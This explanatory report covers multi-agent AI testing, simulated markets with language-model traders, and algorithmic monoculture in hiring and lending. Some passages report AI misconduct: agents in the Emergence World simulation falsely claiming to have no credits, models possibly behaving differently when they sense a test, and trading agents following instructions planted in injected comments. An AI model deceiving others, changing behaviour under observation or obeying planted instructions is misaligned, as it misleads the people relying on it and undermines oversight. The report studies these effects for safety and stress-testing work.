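In every row of the saline table, the suppliers deliver 700 bags and the average hospital receives 70, even when half the hospitals are in trouble. Counting the hospitals with fewer than 50 bags exposes the problem, because it measures whether the wider system still works.

Scoring each agent separately would be misleading. When both kinds of agent are present, the doubling agents obtain more saline, so a test of purchasing success would give a higher score to the model whose behaviour causes the shortages.

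A single measure can mislead even when it covers the whole group. The GPT-5-mini town was one of the safest in Emergence World by number of crimes, but all its agents died. The Claude town had no crimes but had the most confirmed cases of deception. In 18 of these cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none, although records showed that it had some.

Those records were essential, because the AI model that searched for deception was often wrong. It flagged 28 cases in the mixed town, and Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12. Seven were not deception, and there was no way to check the other nine. The model had even flagged agents that truthfully reported thefts and arson. A tester should rely where possible on what the simulation records directly, such as deliveries and stock, and check a sample of any AI judge's verdicts by hand.

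### How many runs

When ten agents in a run influence each other, the complete run counts as one independent observation, not ten. Emergence World's published figures therefore contain one observation for each mix of models.

If a failure occurs in a fraction f of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs 29 runs if it occurs 10% of the time, and 299 if it occurs 1% of the time. Five mixes of purchasing agents, three sizes of shock, and messages on or off make 30 combinations, which would take 870 runs at 29 each. Testers can use fewer runs by trying each combination a few times and then repeating the ones that come closest to failure.

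Measuring a trend can take even more runs. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the chance of success from 10% to about 12%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 3,300 runs at each size, by the usual statistical standards. With 1,024 agents the chance would be about 22%, so comparing 16 agents with 1,024 would take only about 140 runs at each size. Small steps are safer when the agents might do real damage, but a tester learns much more about the trend from sizes that are far apart.

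### Project Logos and wargames

In January 2026 a committee of British lawmakers called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests (Insurance Journal, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests are valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank would instead include AI scenarios in its wider programme of stress tests, including those that cover the whole financial system. It was also working with other authorities on simulations of trading agents.

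BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will test language models together by putting them in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and comparing them with managers that follow fixed rules. The project is a collaboration between the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. If the language models all sell at the same time, the comparison will help identify the cause. If the fixed-rule managers do the same, the cause could be the design of the market rather than the language models.

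In its outline of *Project Logos*, BIS plans to look for the causes of correlated behaviour, test whether stress amplifies it and try out remedies. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) gave examples of possible remedies, such as building public policy aims into agents' goals or adding a switch that stops trading across the market. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing, with no results, but other researchers have already run experiments with AI traders.

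A wargame is another kind of joint test. In each round, people from each organisation decide how to respond to an unfolding event and find out what the others have done. The Bank of England already has experience of similar exercises in financial markets. According to its minutes of the AI Consortium's June meeting, members preferred wargames to forecasts of specific outcomes. They also suggested using wargames where it isn't practical for a person to supervise an AI system.

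Wargames can bring in knowledge that a simulation leaves out. In a saline wargame, a hospital buyer might point out that neighbouring hospitals lend each other bags, or that a supplier always serves its largest customer first. But a wargame takes so much of its participants' time that organisers can rarely repeat it often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. They could use a wargame to find a possible failure, then simulate the same scenario hundreds of times.

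Who can organise a joint test depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three situations. If one company owned all ten hospitals, it could run the saline test itself. If ten separate hospitals bought through a shared platform, they would have to agree on the test and on what to reveal about their agents. If their agents bought from anyone on the open internet, no single body would have authority over all the participants, and a tester would have to guess which other agents might take part.

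### When a simulation counts as evidence

A simulation can show that a failure is possible, but it has to reproduce the failure's causes before anyone uses it to judge how likely the failure is in practice. Here it would need to include the suppliers' rationing rule, though not the lorries that carry the saline. Suppose all ten agents still order 100 bags each, but the suppliers fill orders as they arrive instead of sharing the stock in proportion. The first seven hospitals get 100 bags each and the last three get none. The number of hospitals in trouble rises from zero to three, even though the agents behave the same way.

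The agents also need their real instructions, tools and limits. If the hospitals' software capped every order at 150 bags, at most one hospital would end up below the line under proportional rationing. A test without the cap would exaggerate the danger by showing up to five.

By this standard, Emergence World's crime rates are a poor guide to how often deployed agents break rules, because few deployed agents can starve or attack each other. The idea that a model's behaviour depends on the agents around it is more likely to hold for deployed agents, though it needs testing in realistic settings. Bajaj and colleagues' loan applications include every combination of income, credit score and the other features exactly once, so applicants with the best credit scores are as common as those with the worst. Their experiment is good evidence that order can matter, but the size of the effect would probably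 be different for a real lender.

Agents may also act differently because they are being tested, and Breeden points to evidence that some models do. In a joint test, one agent's remark that the situation looks artificial could influence all the others. Testers can search the agents' messages for such remarks and check whether the results change when the setting is more realistic.

The tester could also check the simulation against a real shortage by giving the agents the information that was available at the time and comparing their orders with the historical ones. If human buyers placed the original orders, the tester learns little from this comparison about whether the agents are realistic, but can still use the records to check whether the simulated suppliers ration stock as real ones do. Replaying the old deliveries to the agents isn't enough, because in a real shortage one hospital's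 larger order reduces what the others receive.

The most convincing check is to predict how the agents will behave in a real shortage before it happens. The hospitals could write down that agents on one model will double their orders within a day of a supplier's warning, then see whether they do so in the next shortage. The shortage wouldn't have to be serious. If the suppliers ration in proportion to orders, a 5% cut in deliveries leaves every hospital with at least 50 bags, however many agents double their orders.

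## What happens when AI agents trade in simulated markets?

Markets are the most studied case of interacting AI models. In simulations, AI agents have corrected wrong prices, inflated bubbles and started runs on a fund, depending on the models, the information they had and the rules of the market. Researchers like markets because they can set an asset's true value and measure how far the price differs from it. All the experiments below are simulations or laboratory games with no real money at stake.

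### Do models copy other traders?

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow others. For the herding test mentioned earlier, Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

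An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act in turn, and each can buy, sell or do nothing. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50, and a computer adjusts it after each trade.

In one version, the computer treats every trade as informed, so traders always do best by following their own signals. For example, two purchases raise the price to 84.5. A trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at 70 and sell, while a trader with a good signal should value it at 93 and buy.

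In the other version, the computer sets the price as if traders probably know nothing, so two purchases raise it only to about 58. A trader with a bad signal should still value the asset at about 69, so they would do better to join the crowd and buy.

| | Models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| **Price reflects past trades fully** | | |
| Followed their own signal | 61% | 46% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 9% | 19% |
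| **Price lags behind past trades** | | |
| Followed their own signal | 97% | 51% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 0% | 12% |

The models herded less than the professionals, but this was partly a mistake. When the price lagged, herding would have been the better choice in about 37% of their decisions, and they never did it. Their written reasoning suggests this was because they often ignored what earlier trades revealed. In nearly two-thirds of cases, they valued the asset from their signal alone, at 70 or 30. This also explains why some of them traded against the crowd in the first version. At a price of 84.5, a model that values the asset at 70 will sell even if its signal is good.

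Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding was the best choice. With the lagging price, the models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. A firm that tuned its trading agents for profit could therefore remove much of their apparent resistance to herding.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its own signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37%. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time, although its instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the reversed colours well.

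Hansen and Lee distinguish herding from monoculture, which they did not test. Suppose nine traders each follow their own signal, and each signal is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If all nine receive the same signal, they are all wrong together 30% of the time. No trader copies another in either case, so both groups would get a perfect score on a test for herding.

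### When the shared information is wrong

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* covers the case of shared information. In each simulated market, agents running on one family of models traded a single asset alongside "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. The price rose or fell according to the average order. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The main outcome measure was the average gap between the price and the true value.

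When the models received a roughly accurate estimate of the true value, the gap shrank steadily as they replaced more of the noise traders. With no noise traders left, it averaged 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scores highest of the three on general benchmarks, but it placed the smallest orders for a given mispricing, so prices in its market corrected more slowly.

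The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. This time, the gap grew as the models' share of the market rose. With only models trading, it was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. The share of the models' orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with harmless comments to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

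This is good evidence that shared misinformation can turn a stabilising group into a destabilising one. The size of the effect is less informative because the comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily models obey instructions hidden in their data. The experiment included no human traders, who might also have believed eight unanimous analysts, and noise traders can't be misled because they don't read anything. The researchers ran each combination only three times.

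They did not test a market with several model families, but their theory suggests that mixing families would only partly help. The theory attributes some of the similarity between agents to their model family and the rest to their surroundings, and mixing families reduces only the first part. In these markets, the surroundings included the news and the agents' starting positions. All the agents started with the same cash and holdings, so they tended to hit their limits at about the same time.

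### Do better models act more alike?

The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on a separate test, in which seven models each decided how to trade in 64 scenarios. The researchers estimated how strongly each model's orders responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted the part of the orders explained by that response. They then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

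Pairs of more capable models matched more closely. Capability and a shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on the measure of capability. The average of a very large group of such models would still have about half the variance of a single model, roughly the same as the average of two independent traders.

The data are too thin to support the paper's conclusion that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but the paper lists two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven contains only three pairs from the same company. In the benchmark comparisons described earlier, models from the same family were consistently more alike. The 21 pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, and this makes the link with capability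 look more certain than it is.

Some of the similarity may also be harmless. The scenarios varied in recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. If the capable models all responded sensibly to these differences while the weaker ones responded erratically, the capable models would look more alike without sharing any mistake.

Whether acting alike hurts players depends on the game. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players each choose one of two sides. Players on the less crowded side gain a point and the others lose one. The game resembles a market in which traders profit by selling when most people want to buy.

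Each of the 11 agents ran on either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and could see which side had won the last three rounds. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and only the last 50 counted.

| Agents on the stronger model | Their advantage, in points per round | Correlation between their choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | – |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| 6 | −0.33 | 0.25 |

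The weaker model's agents were almost uncorrelated. Chong and colleagues derived the share of players at which the stronger model should lose its advantage:

critical share = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Here each weaker agent picks one side with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. The critical share is the share of stronger agents at which the two groups' biases cancel out. With ε estimated at 0.039 and q at 0.737, the predicted critical share is 14%, or between one and two agents out of 11. The measured share was 13%, though the plausible range for the prediction was wide, from 7% to 25%.

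The loss with six agents is partly arithmetic, because six out of 11 is a majority. If all six choose the same side, they lose whatever the others do. Any shared habit would produce this result, even one unrelated to outguessing the weaker agents. The advantage of a single strong agent could easily be chance, since its standard error is 0.13 and no set-up had more than three runs.

Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choice. With six strong agents, the correlation between their choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still lost to the weaker agents by 0.24 points a round in the single run. In the logs, few choices followed the number, so the run tested only the effect of offering agents a source of randomness.

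### Bubbles without bad news

In a bubble, by contrast, it pays to agree with the crowd for as long as prices keep rising. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 laboratory experiment in which six people forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. Their forecasts for the next period determine the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. Forecasters earn up to 1,300 points per period for accuracy, and nothing if they are wrong by 7 or more. They know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula.

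Under these rules, if the forecasters all make the same mistake about the asset's value, the price ends up close to their forecast. If all six keep forecasting 100, the price settles at 98.1 and each earns about 1,200 points per period. If one keeps forecasting 60, the asset's actual value, while the others stay at 100, the price is 91.7 and that forecaster earns nothing.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets of six copies of itself. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. No forecast could exceed 1,000.

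| Behaviour among copies | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubble in every run | o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| Bubble in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| Price at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |
| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | Seven others, including GPT-4.1 and Gemma |

The human groups in 2008 produced bubbles in five of six markets. Among the models, those of moderate ability produced most of the bubbles. The weakest did not extrapolate trends strongly enough to create them, and the most capable usually calculated that the asset was worth 60.

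Small changes to a single model could also determine whether a bubble formed. Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in all 20 runs when it reasoned before answering, and in none of 40 runs when Saxena and colleagues switched its reasoning off. When they told the version without reasoning to look for curved price trends, bubbles formed in 52% of runs.

Some models may have done well because their training data described the experiment. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could both identify the 2008 study from its instructions, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which its prompt did not contain. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this explains the main results. The results for o3 support their view, since it also recognised the study but produced a bubble every time.

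### Six different models in one market

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Two of the models had always produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, two had never done so but had made biased forecasts, and two had stayed at or near 60. A bubble formed in 26 of the 50 runs. In six of those runs, the first half was fairly calm and the turbulence came in the second half.

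The researchers also split the squared forecasting errors into a part common to the whole group and a part that varied between agents. The common part made up 41% of the total. For six forecasters with independent errors of equal size, it would be about one-sixth, or 17%. By the effective-number formula, a common share of 41% corresponds to about 2.4 independent forecasters.

As in Spiro's test of three forecasters, the shared outcome probably explains some of this, because almost everyone's forecast is suddenly too high when a bubble bursts. Still, putting six different models in the market did not make their errors independent.

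GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had stayed near 60 when trading among copies of themselves. If both had kept forecasting 60 here, the price could not have risen above about 657, even if the other four had forecast the maximum of 1,000. It rose well above that, so at least one of the two must have started to follow the trend.

Saxena and colleagues placed Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in separate markets, each with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash began to forecast what the others would forecast and earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents around it. It also made bubbles collapse faster. After the peak, the price took 5.9 periods to halve, compared with 8.6 when all six agents were Qwen. GPT-5 Mini followed the trend more cautiously. It earned only 320 points per period, but bubbles took 9.2 periods to build up, compared with 6.6 in the all-Qwen market.

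Gemini 3 Flash was perfectly steady among copies of itself, but among unsteady agents it became a source of instability by doing its job well. However, Saxena and colleagues found widely varying outcomes in only one combination of models. All the markets with five Qwen agents, for example, produced bubbles.

### Runs on a fund

A run begins when investors withdraw because they expect others to. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, simulated a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could choose to leave early. An investor who leaves receives 1. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

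2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave, at the expense of those who stay.

If θ is 0.6 and nobody leaves, staying pays 1.2. If the other 29 investors leave, staying pays only 0.79, so the last investor should leave too. Below a θ of 0.5 everyone should leave, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do.

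Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, an older method in which a program tries each action many times and keeps a running estimate of its payoff. The other was DeepSeek R1, a language model that reasoned from a description of the game. Both kinds made the right choice when the fund was very weak or very strong. In between, the Q-learners all switched from leaving to staying at the same θ, about 0.56, in every run. The R1 agents split, even though they had the same prompt and the lowest randomness setting. Some assumed the rest would stay, while others prepared for the worst.

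The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund's investments now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff was unchanged. R1 behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learners kept leaving at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying was always better on average.

The cause is how Q-learning updates its estimates. Suppose θ is 0.8, so that staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Each default cuts a Q-learner's estimate by 10%, and five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate falls below 1, the program stays only when it is experimenting, which it does less and less as training goes on, so it has few chances to correct the estimate. Because a default lowers the estimate of every agent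 that stayed, it can bring many agents closer to leaving at the same time.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a short article on the same work, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) conclude that an AI system's architecture is itself a source of financial instability. But the comparison does not quite isolate architecture, because R1 received the payoff formula and the probability of default, while the Q-learners had to learn both from experience. A language model that had to learn from a few losses might also become more cautious.

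R1's behaviour also depended on the information it received. When each agent received a slightly different estimate of the fund's strength, they all adopted the same kind of rule, leaving if the estimate fell below a certain level. Their decisions then closely matched economic theory. The Q-learners left more often than the theory predicts when these estimates were imprecise. Anand and colleagues did not test funds with both kinds of investor, leaving that to future work.

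### Why the results seem to conflict

Hansen and Lee's results suggest that AI could make markets calmer, while the misinformation experiment suggests the opposite. Both can be right, because less herding doesn't protect against a common shock. A model that never copies other traders can still read the same false report as everyone else. A trader who ignored the comments and watched informed traders instead might even have avoided the mistake.

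The forecasting market rewards agreement and the Minority Game rewards difference, so the same degree of similarity between models can help them in one and hurt them in the other. This helps explain the confusing role of ability. Six copies of Gemini 3 Flash agreed completely on a price of 60, which kept the market stable. Six copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to choose the same side in the Minority Game, which made them lose.

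Hardly any model appears in more than one of these studies, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the game from those of the model. Newer versions of a model can behave very differently from older ones, as the test with red and green signals showed. Wording also matters. When Anand and colleagues described the same choice without mentioning a fund, R1 agents were less likely to choose the equivalent of leaving. Running one set of models through all the games, with several versions of each prompt, would show which findings depend on the models and which on the set-up.

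### How far this is from a live market

These simulations leave out much of what turns a fall in prices into a crisis. Their agents trade or forecast one asset, or choose whether to leave one fund. Debt never forces an agent to sell when prices fall, and losses never spread to other markets. As with the benchmark results, real firms' own instructions and data could make their agents either more alike or less alike than these tests suggest.

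In the misinformation experiment, the damage grew with the models' share of the market, but none of these studies measures that share in real markets. The British survey described earlier suggests that agents seldom trade without human involvement. Saxena and colleagues mention a trial by the company Nof1 in which six leading models each received $10,000 to trade in real markets. Accounts that small can show how models choose trades, but they are unlikely to move prices, so they can't show what happens when many models react to price changes they caused.

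A record of joint failures does not show what caused them. Hansen and Lee knew every trader's private signal, so they could tell when a trader had ignored its own. To do the same in a live market, a supervisor would need to know what each agent had read before it traded.

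## Is it harmful when everyone relies on one model?

When everyone relies on one model, the overall quality of decisions can fall and the same people can be rejected everywhere, but neither harm always happens. The loss of quality is small in most worked examples, and whether the same people are rejected everywhere depends largely on whether the number of places, such as jobs, is fixed. Most of the arguments are theoretical and concern hiring, though researchers have also tested some deployed systems.

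### Two hospitals and three nurses

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that sharing a more accurate algorithm can leave a group of firms worse off, even if the algorithm never breaks down.

Suppose two hospitals each want to hire one nurse, and three people apply. Ana would be worth 2 to either hospital, Ben 1 and Cal 0, but the hospitals don't know this. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm available to both. A random draw decides which hospital hires first, and the other then hires the highest remaining candidate on its list.

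In one of the standard models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number. The higher the number, the more accurate the rankings. If it is 2 for the hospitals' own rankings and 2.15 for the algorithm, the results are:

| | Both use their own rankings | Both use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a ranking puts Ana first | 57.1% | 59.5% |
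| Chance that neither hospital hires Ana | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| Average total value of the two hires | 2.483 | 2.466 |

The algorithm is better at spotting Ana, but she is more likely to go without a job when both hospitals use it. If their shared ranking puts her last, neither hires her. Ranking separately gives her another chance, because the second hospital makes its own assessment even if the first overlooks her.

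Each hospital still has a reason to adopt the algorithm. If the other hospital uses its own ranking, adopting the algorithm raises the average value of a hospital's hire from 1.241 to 1.272. If the other already uses the algorithm, adopting it raises the value from 1.230 to 1.233. Both therefore adopt it and average 1.233, although they would have averaged 1.241 if neither had adopted it.

This trap exists only when the algorithm puts Ana first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a hospital does better with its own ranking once the other has adopted the algorithm. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the loss of a second ranking.

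Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate shared algorithm would create the trap. The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in the model above. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, the first condition fails and sharing a ranking makes no difference.

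The loss in the nurse example is 0.7%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a two-firm example where it is about 4%, and a three-firm example where each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They can also construct cases where bad hires cost more than they produce and the total value becomes negative.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a limit of two, which means that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one self-interested firms reach. Half the possible value could still be lost, though they add that the loss can be much smaller outside unusual cases. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem, so he is partly answering his own argument.

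### Rejected everywhere

The other main argument concerns the people whom the algorithms judge. Outcome homogenisation is the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term and a way to measure it:

homogenisation = share of people whom every model fails / share expected if the models failed independently

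If three lenders each refuse 20% of applicants independently, 0.8% of applicants will get three refusals. If 4% actually do, the measure is 5.

The researchers trained models on census and credit data, giving the models either the same records or separate samples of the same size. Models that shared records usually failed the same people more often, although their error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, models built on CLIP, an OpenAI image model, failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The models in each experiment had different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance, so the experiments did not closely resemble several firms making the same decision.

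*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial services from 2020 to 2022. On one set of speech recordings, services from Microsoft, IBM and Google failed 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the time. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Improvements to one service also did little for people whom all three had failed. Across 11 datasets, cases that all three got wrong made up 27% of those a service could have improved on, but only about 10% of those it newly got right when it improved.

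Those services predate today's language models, and the people in that study weren't applying for anything. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million real job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, compared with the roughly 3% expected if each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none.

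In a simulation with 939 of the applicants, no one was rejected by all 495 models. But applicants would have needed to try 25 models to cut the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application made in that time.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there closely matched what independent decisions would produce. However, the fictional applicants were equally appealing by design, which weakens the contrast. Real applicants differ in suitability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used its own recruiters. The researchers had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they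 could not tell how much of the overlap in rejections was unjustified.

The best evidence on recent language models comes from a simulation in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), in which ten open models from different companies chose between two candidates for an interview. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine models chose that candidate less than half the time. If the models had chosen independently and at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual figure was 5.6% before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and 17.3% after it.

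Some of this agreement is probably desirable, since post-training also made the models pay more attention to qualifications. But when only the graduation dates in a candidate's career were changed, exclusion after post-training averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

Using different models seems to help compared with using a single one. In their résumé tests, Kim and colleagues found somewhat more exclusion when hypothetical firms all used models from the same company, or all used the latest models, than when they picked models at random. Having all the firms use exactly the same model had a much larger effect.

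### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, even if every firm uses the same algorithm. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next firm hires the runner-up. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed and firms fill every job, the same number of candidates end up without a job, however many algorithms the firms use.

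They illustrate this with two firms and three candidates, A, B and C. If the firms share one algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C comes last and is not hired in two of them. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is not hired if the first firm ranks A first (two of its six rankings) and the second firm ranks B above C (three of six), which gives six pairs. Swapping A and B gives another six. C is therefore not hired in 12 of 36 cases, or one in three, the same proportion as with a shared algorithm.

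The arithmetic is right, but the example's assumptions guarantee the result. Two jobs for three people always leave one person without a job, and if every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has the same chance of being left out. The example does not show whether the right person is left out, which was Kleinberg and Raghavan's concern, or whether it is the same person every time.

Suppose the rankings never change but the firms hire again each year in a random order. With one algorithm, the same candidate is left without a job every year. With two, this still happens in 30 of the 36 pairs of rankings, and in the other 6 the hiring order affects who is left out. A second algorithm therefore helps a little in this example. Hedden and Raghavan add that a good algorithm would update its rankings as people gain experience, which could also change who is left out.

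Their reply applies directly to Bone and colleagues' experiment. Each comparison ended with one of the two candidates being chosen, so the models' agreement could not reduce the number of interviews, only concentrate them on the same people. The reply is not an objection to the age gap, which concerns who misses out rather than how many people do.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that either a single shared algorithm or a mix of different ones could exclude whole groups more, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. They also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes every decision. The pymetrics records partly support this, since researchers could compare 1,746 positions because one company held all the data. But bias in a shared system can still be missed when the results are pooled. Across all positions together, Black applicants were recommended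 at 90% of the rate of white applicants, above the 80% mark that American regulators use as a warning sign. When positions were examined separately, 10.6% of them showed a statistically significant gap beyond that mark for Black applicants.

The reply also covers who ends up with a job but not how long the search takes. Hedden and Raghavan see little value in passing a first screening if it doesn't lead to a job. But if an applicant needs 25 applications instead of 10, the extra months without pay are a harm, even if total employment stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real candidates don't apply everywhere, and that firms that all pursue the same people may fail to fill some posts.

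### When places are not fixed

Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hires anyone above a fixed score, more people get jobs when the firms use different algorithms. They object that this assumes there are extra jobs to fill. The objection works for hiring, but many other decisions don't involve a fixed number of places. A speech service that learns to understand one person's accent can still understand everyone else's, so the failures that Toups and colleagues counted have nothing to do with scarcity.

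Credit is a less clear case. Hedden and Raghavan treat it like hiring because lenders have a set amount of money to lend. This may describe a small lender, but it fits a bank less well if the bank approves anyone above a fixed credit score and invests its remaining money elsewhere.

Suppose three such banks each refuse 10% of the people who would repay, and everyone applies to all three. If the banks share an algorithm, 10% of these people can't get a loan anywhere, compared with 0.1% if the banks' algorithms make independent errors. The reply fails here because the banks can approve more people.

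However, using different algorithms also gives unreliable borrowers more chances to get a loan. If each of three banks wrongly approves 10% of people who would default, 10% of those people can get a loan when the banks share an algorithm, but 27.1% can when the banks' errors are independent. Real models fall somewhere in between, because their errors are partly correlated.

Fraud checks involve a similar trade-off. Suppose each of ten banks has a check that 5% of fraud schemes can beat. If the banks share the check, those 5% work at all ten. If the checks are independent, about 40% of schemes work at one bank or more, but almost none work at all ten. Either way, a scheme can fool 0.5 banks on average. A shared check is more dangerous if criminals can copy a successful scheme quickly, while separate checks are more dangerous if criminals can easily try every bank. A shared check also causes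 all ten banks to reject the honest customers it wrongly flags, even though there is no shortage of accounts to justify excluding them.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes the concern about monoculture as one about severe bottlenecks, where many opportunities depend on the same decision. This explains the fraud example better than counting algorithms does. A shared algorithm does less harm to people who can appeal to a human or get what they need another way.

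### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan take the argument about decision quality more seriously. Several algorithms together can contain more information than one, so a group that relies on a single algorithm may lose some of it. But they point out that a single algorithm could average the scores of all the others.

In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they shared the average of many independent scores. Firms with separate scores came a close second, and firms that shared one unaveraged score came last. Averaging did best because every hiring decision used all the available information.

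The simulations assumed independent errors, but averaging helps much less when errors are correlated, as the effective-number formula shows. Hedden and Raghavan note that correlation also weakens the case for separate algorithms.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train several models on one dataset so that they rarely all fail the same person. Retraining on the same data helps when mistakes come from randomness in training, but not when the data lack the necessary examples.

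For instance, suppose one in every 1,000 applicants belongs to a small group of reliable borrowers with unusual records. A sample of 1,000 past applications has a 37% chance of containing nobody from this group. Ten banks that all train on a sample without them might all refuse such people, however many times they retrain on it. If the banks instead pool ten separate samples of that size, the chance that the group is missing falls to about 1 in 22,000. This supports Hedden and Raghavan's point, because one model trained on all the data may serve the group better than ten models trained on a tenth each, although a single example may not be enough to learn from.

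Separate algorithms may also learn more about candidates over time. If a good nurse performs badly in her first few weeks, an algorithm that always picks the best-looking candidate may never choose her again. If hospitals share a record, they will all then ignore her, whereas a hospital with its own record may hire her and find out how good she is. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms did better than one ordinary shared algorithm. An algorithm that started with everyone's information made even better hires and revealed the best candidates about as well as the separate ones did. Hedden and Raghavan also note that large online platforms already deliberately try uncertain options.

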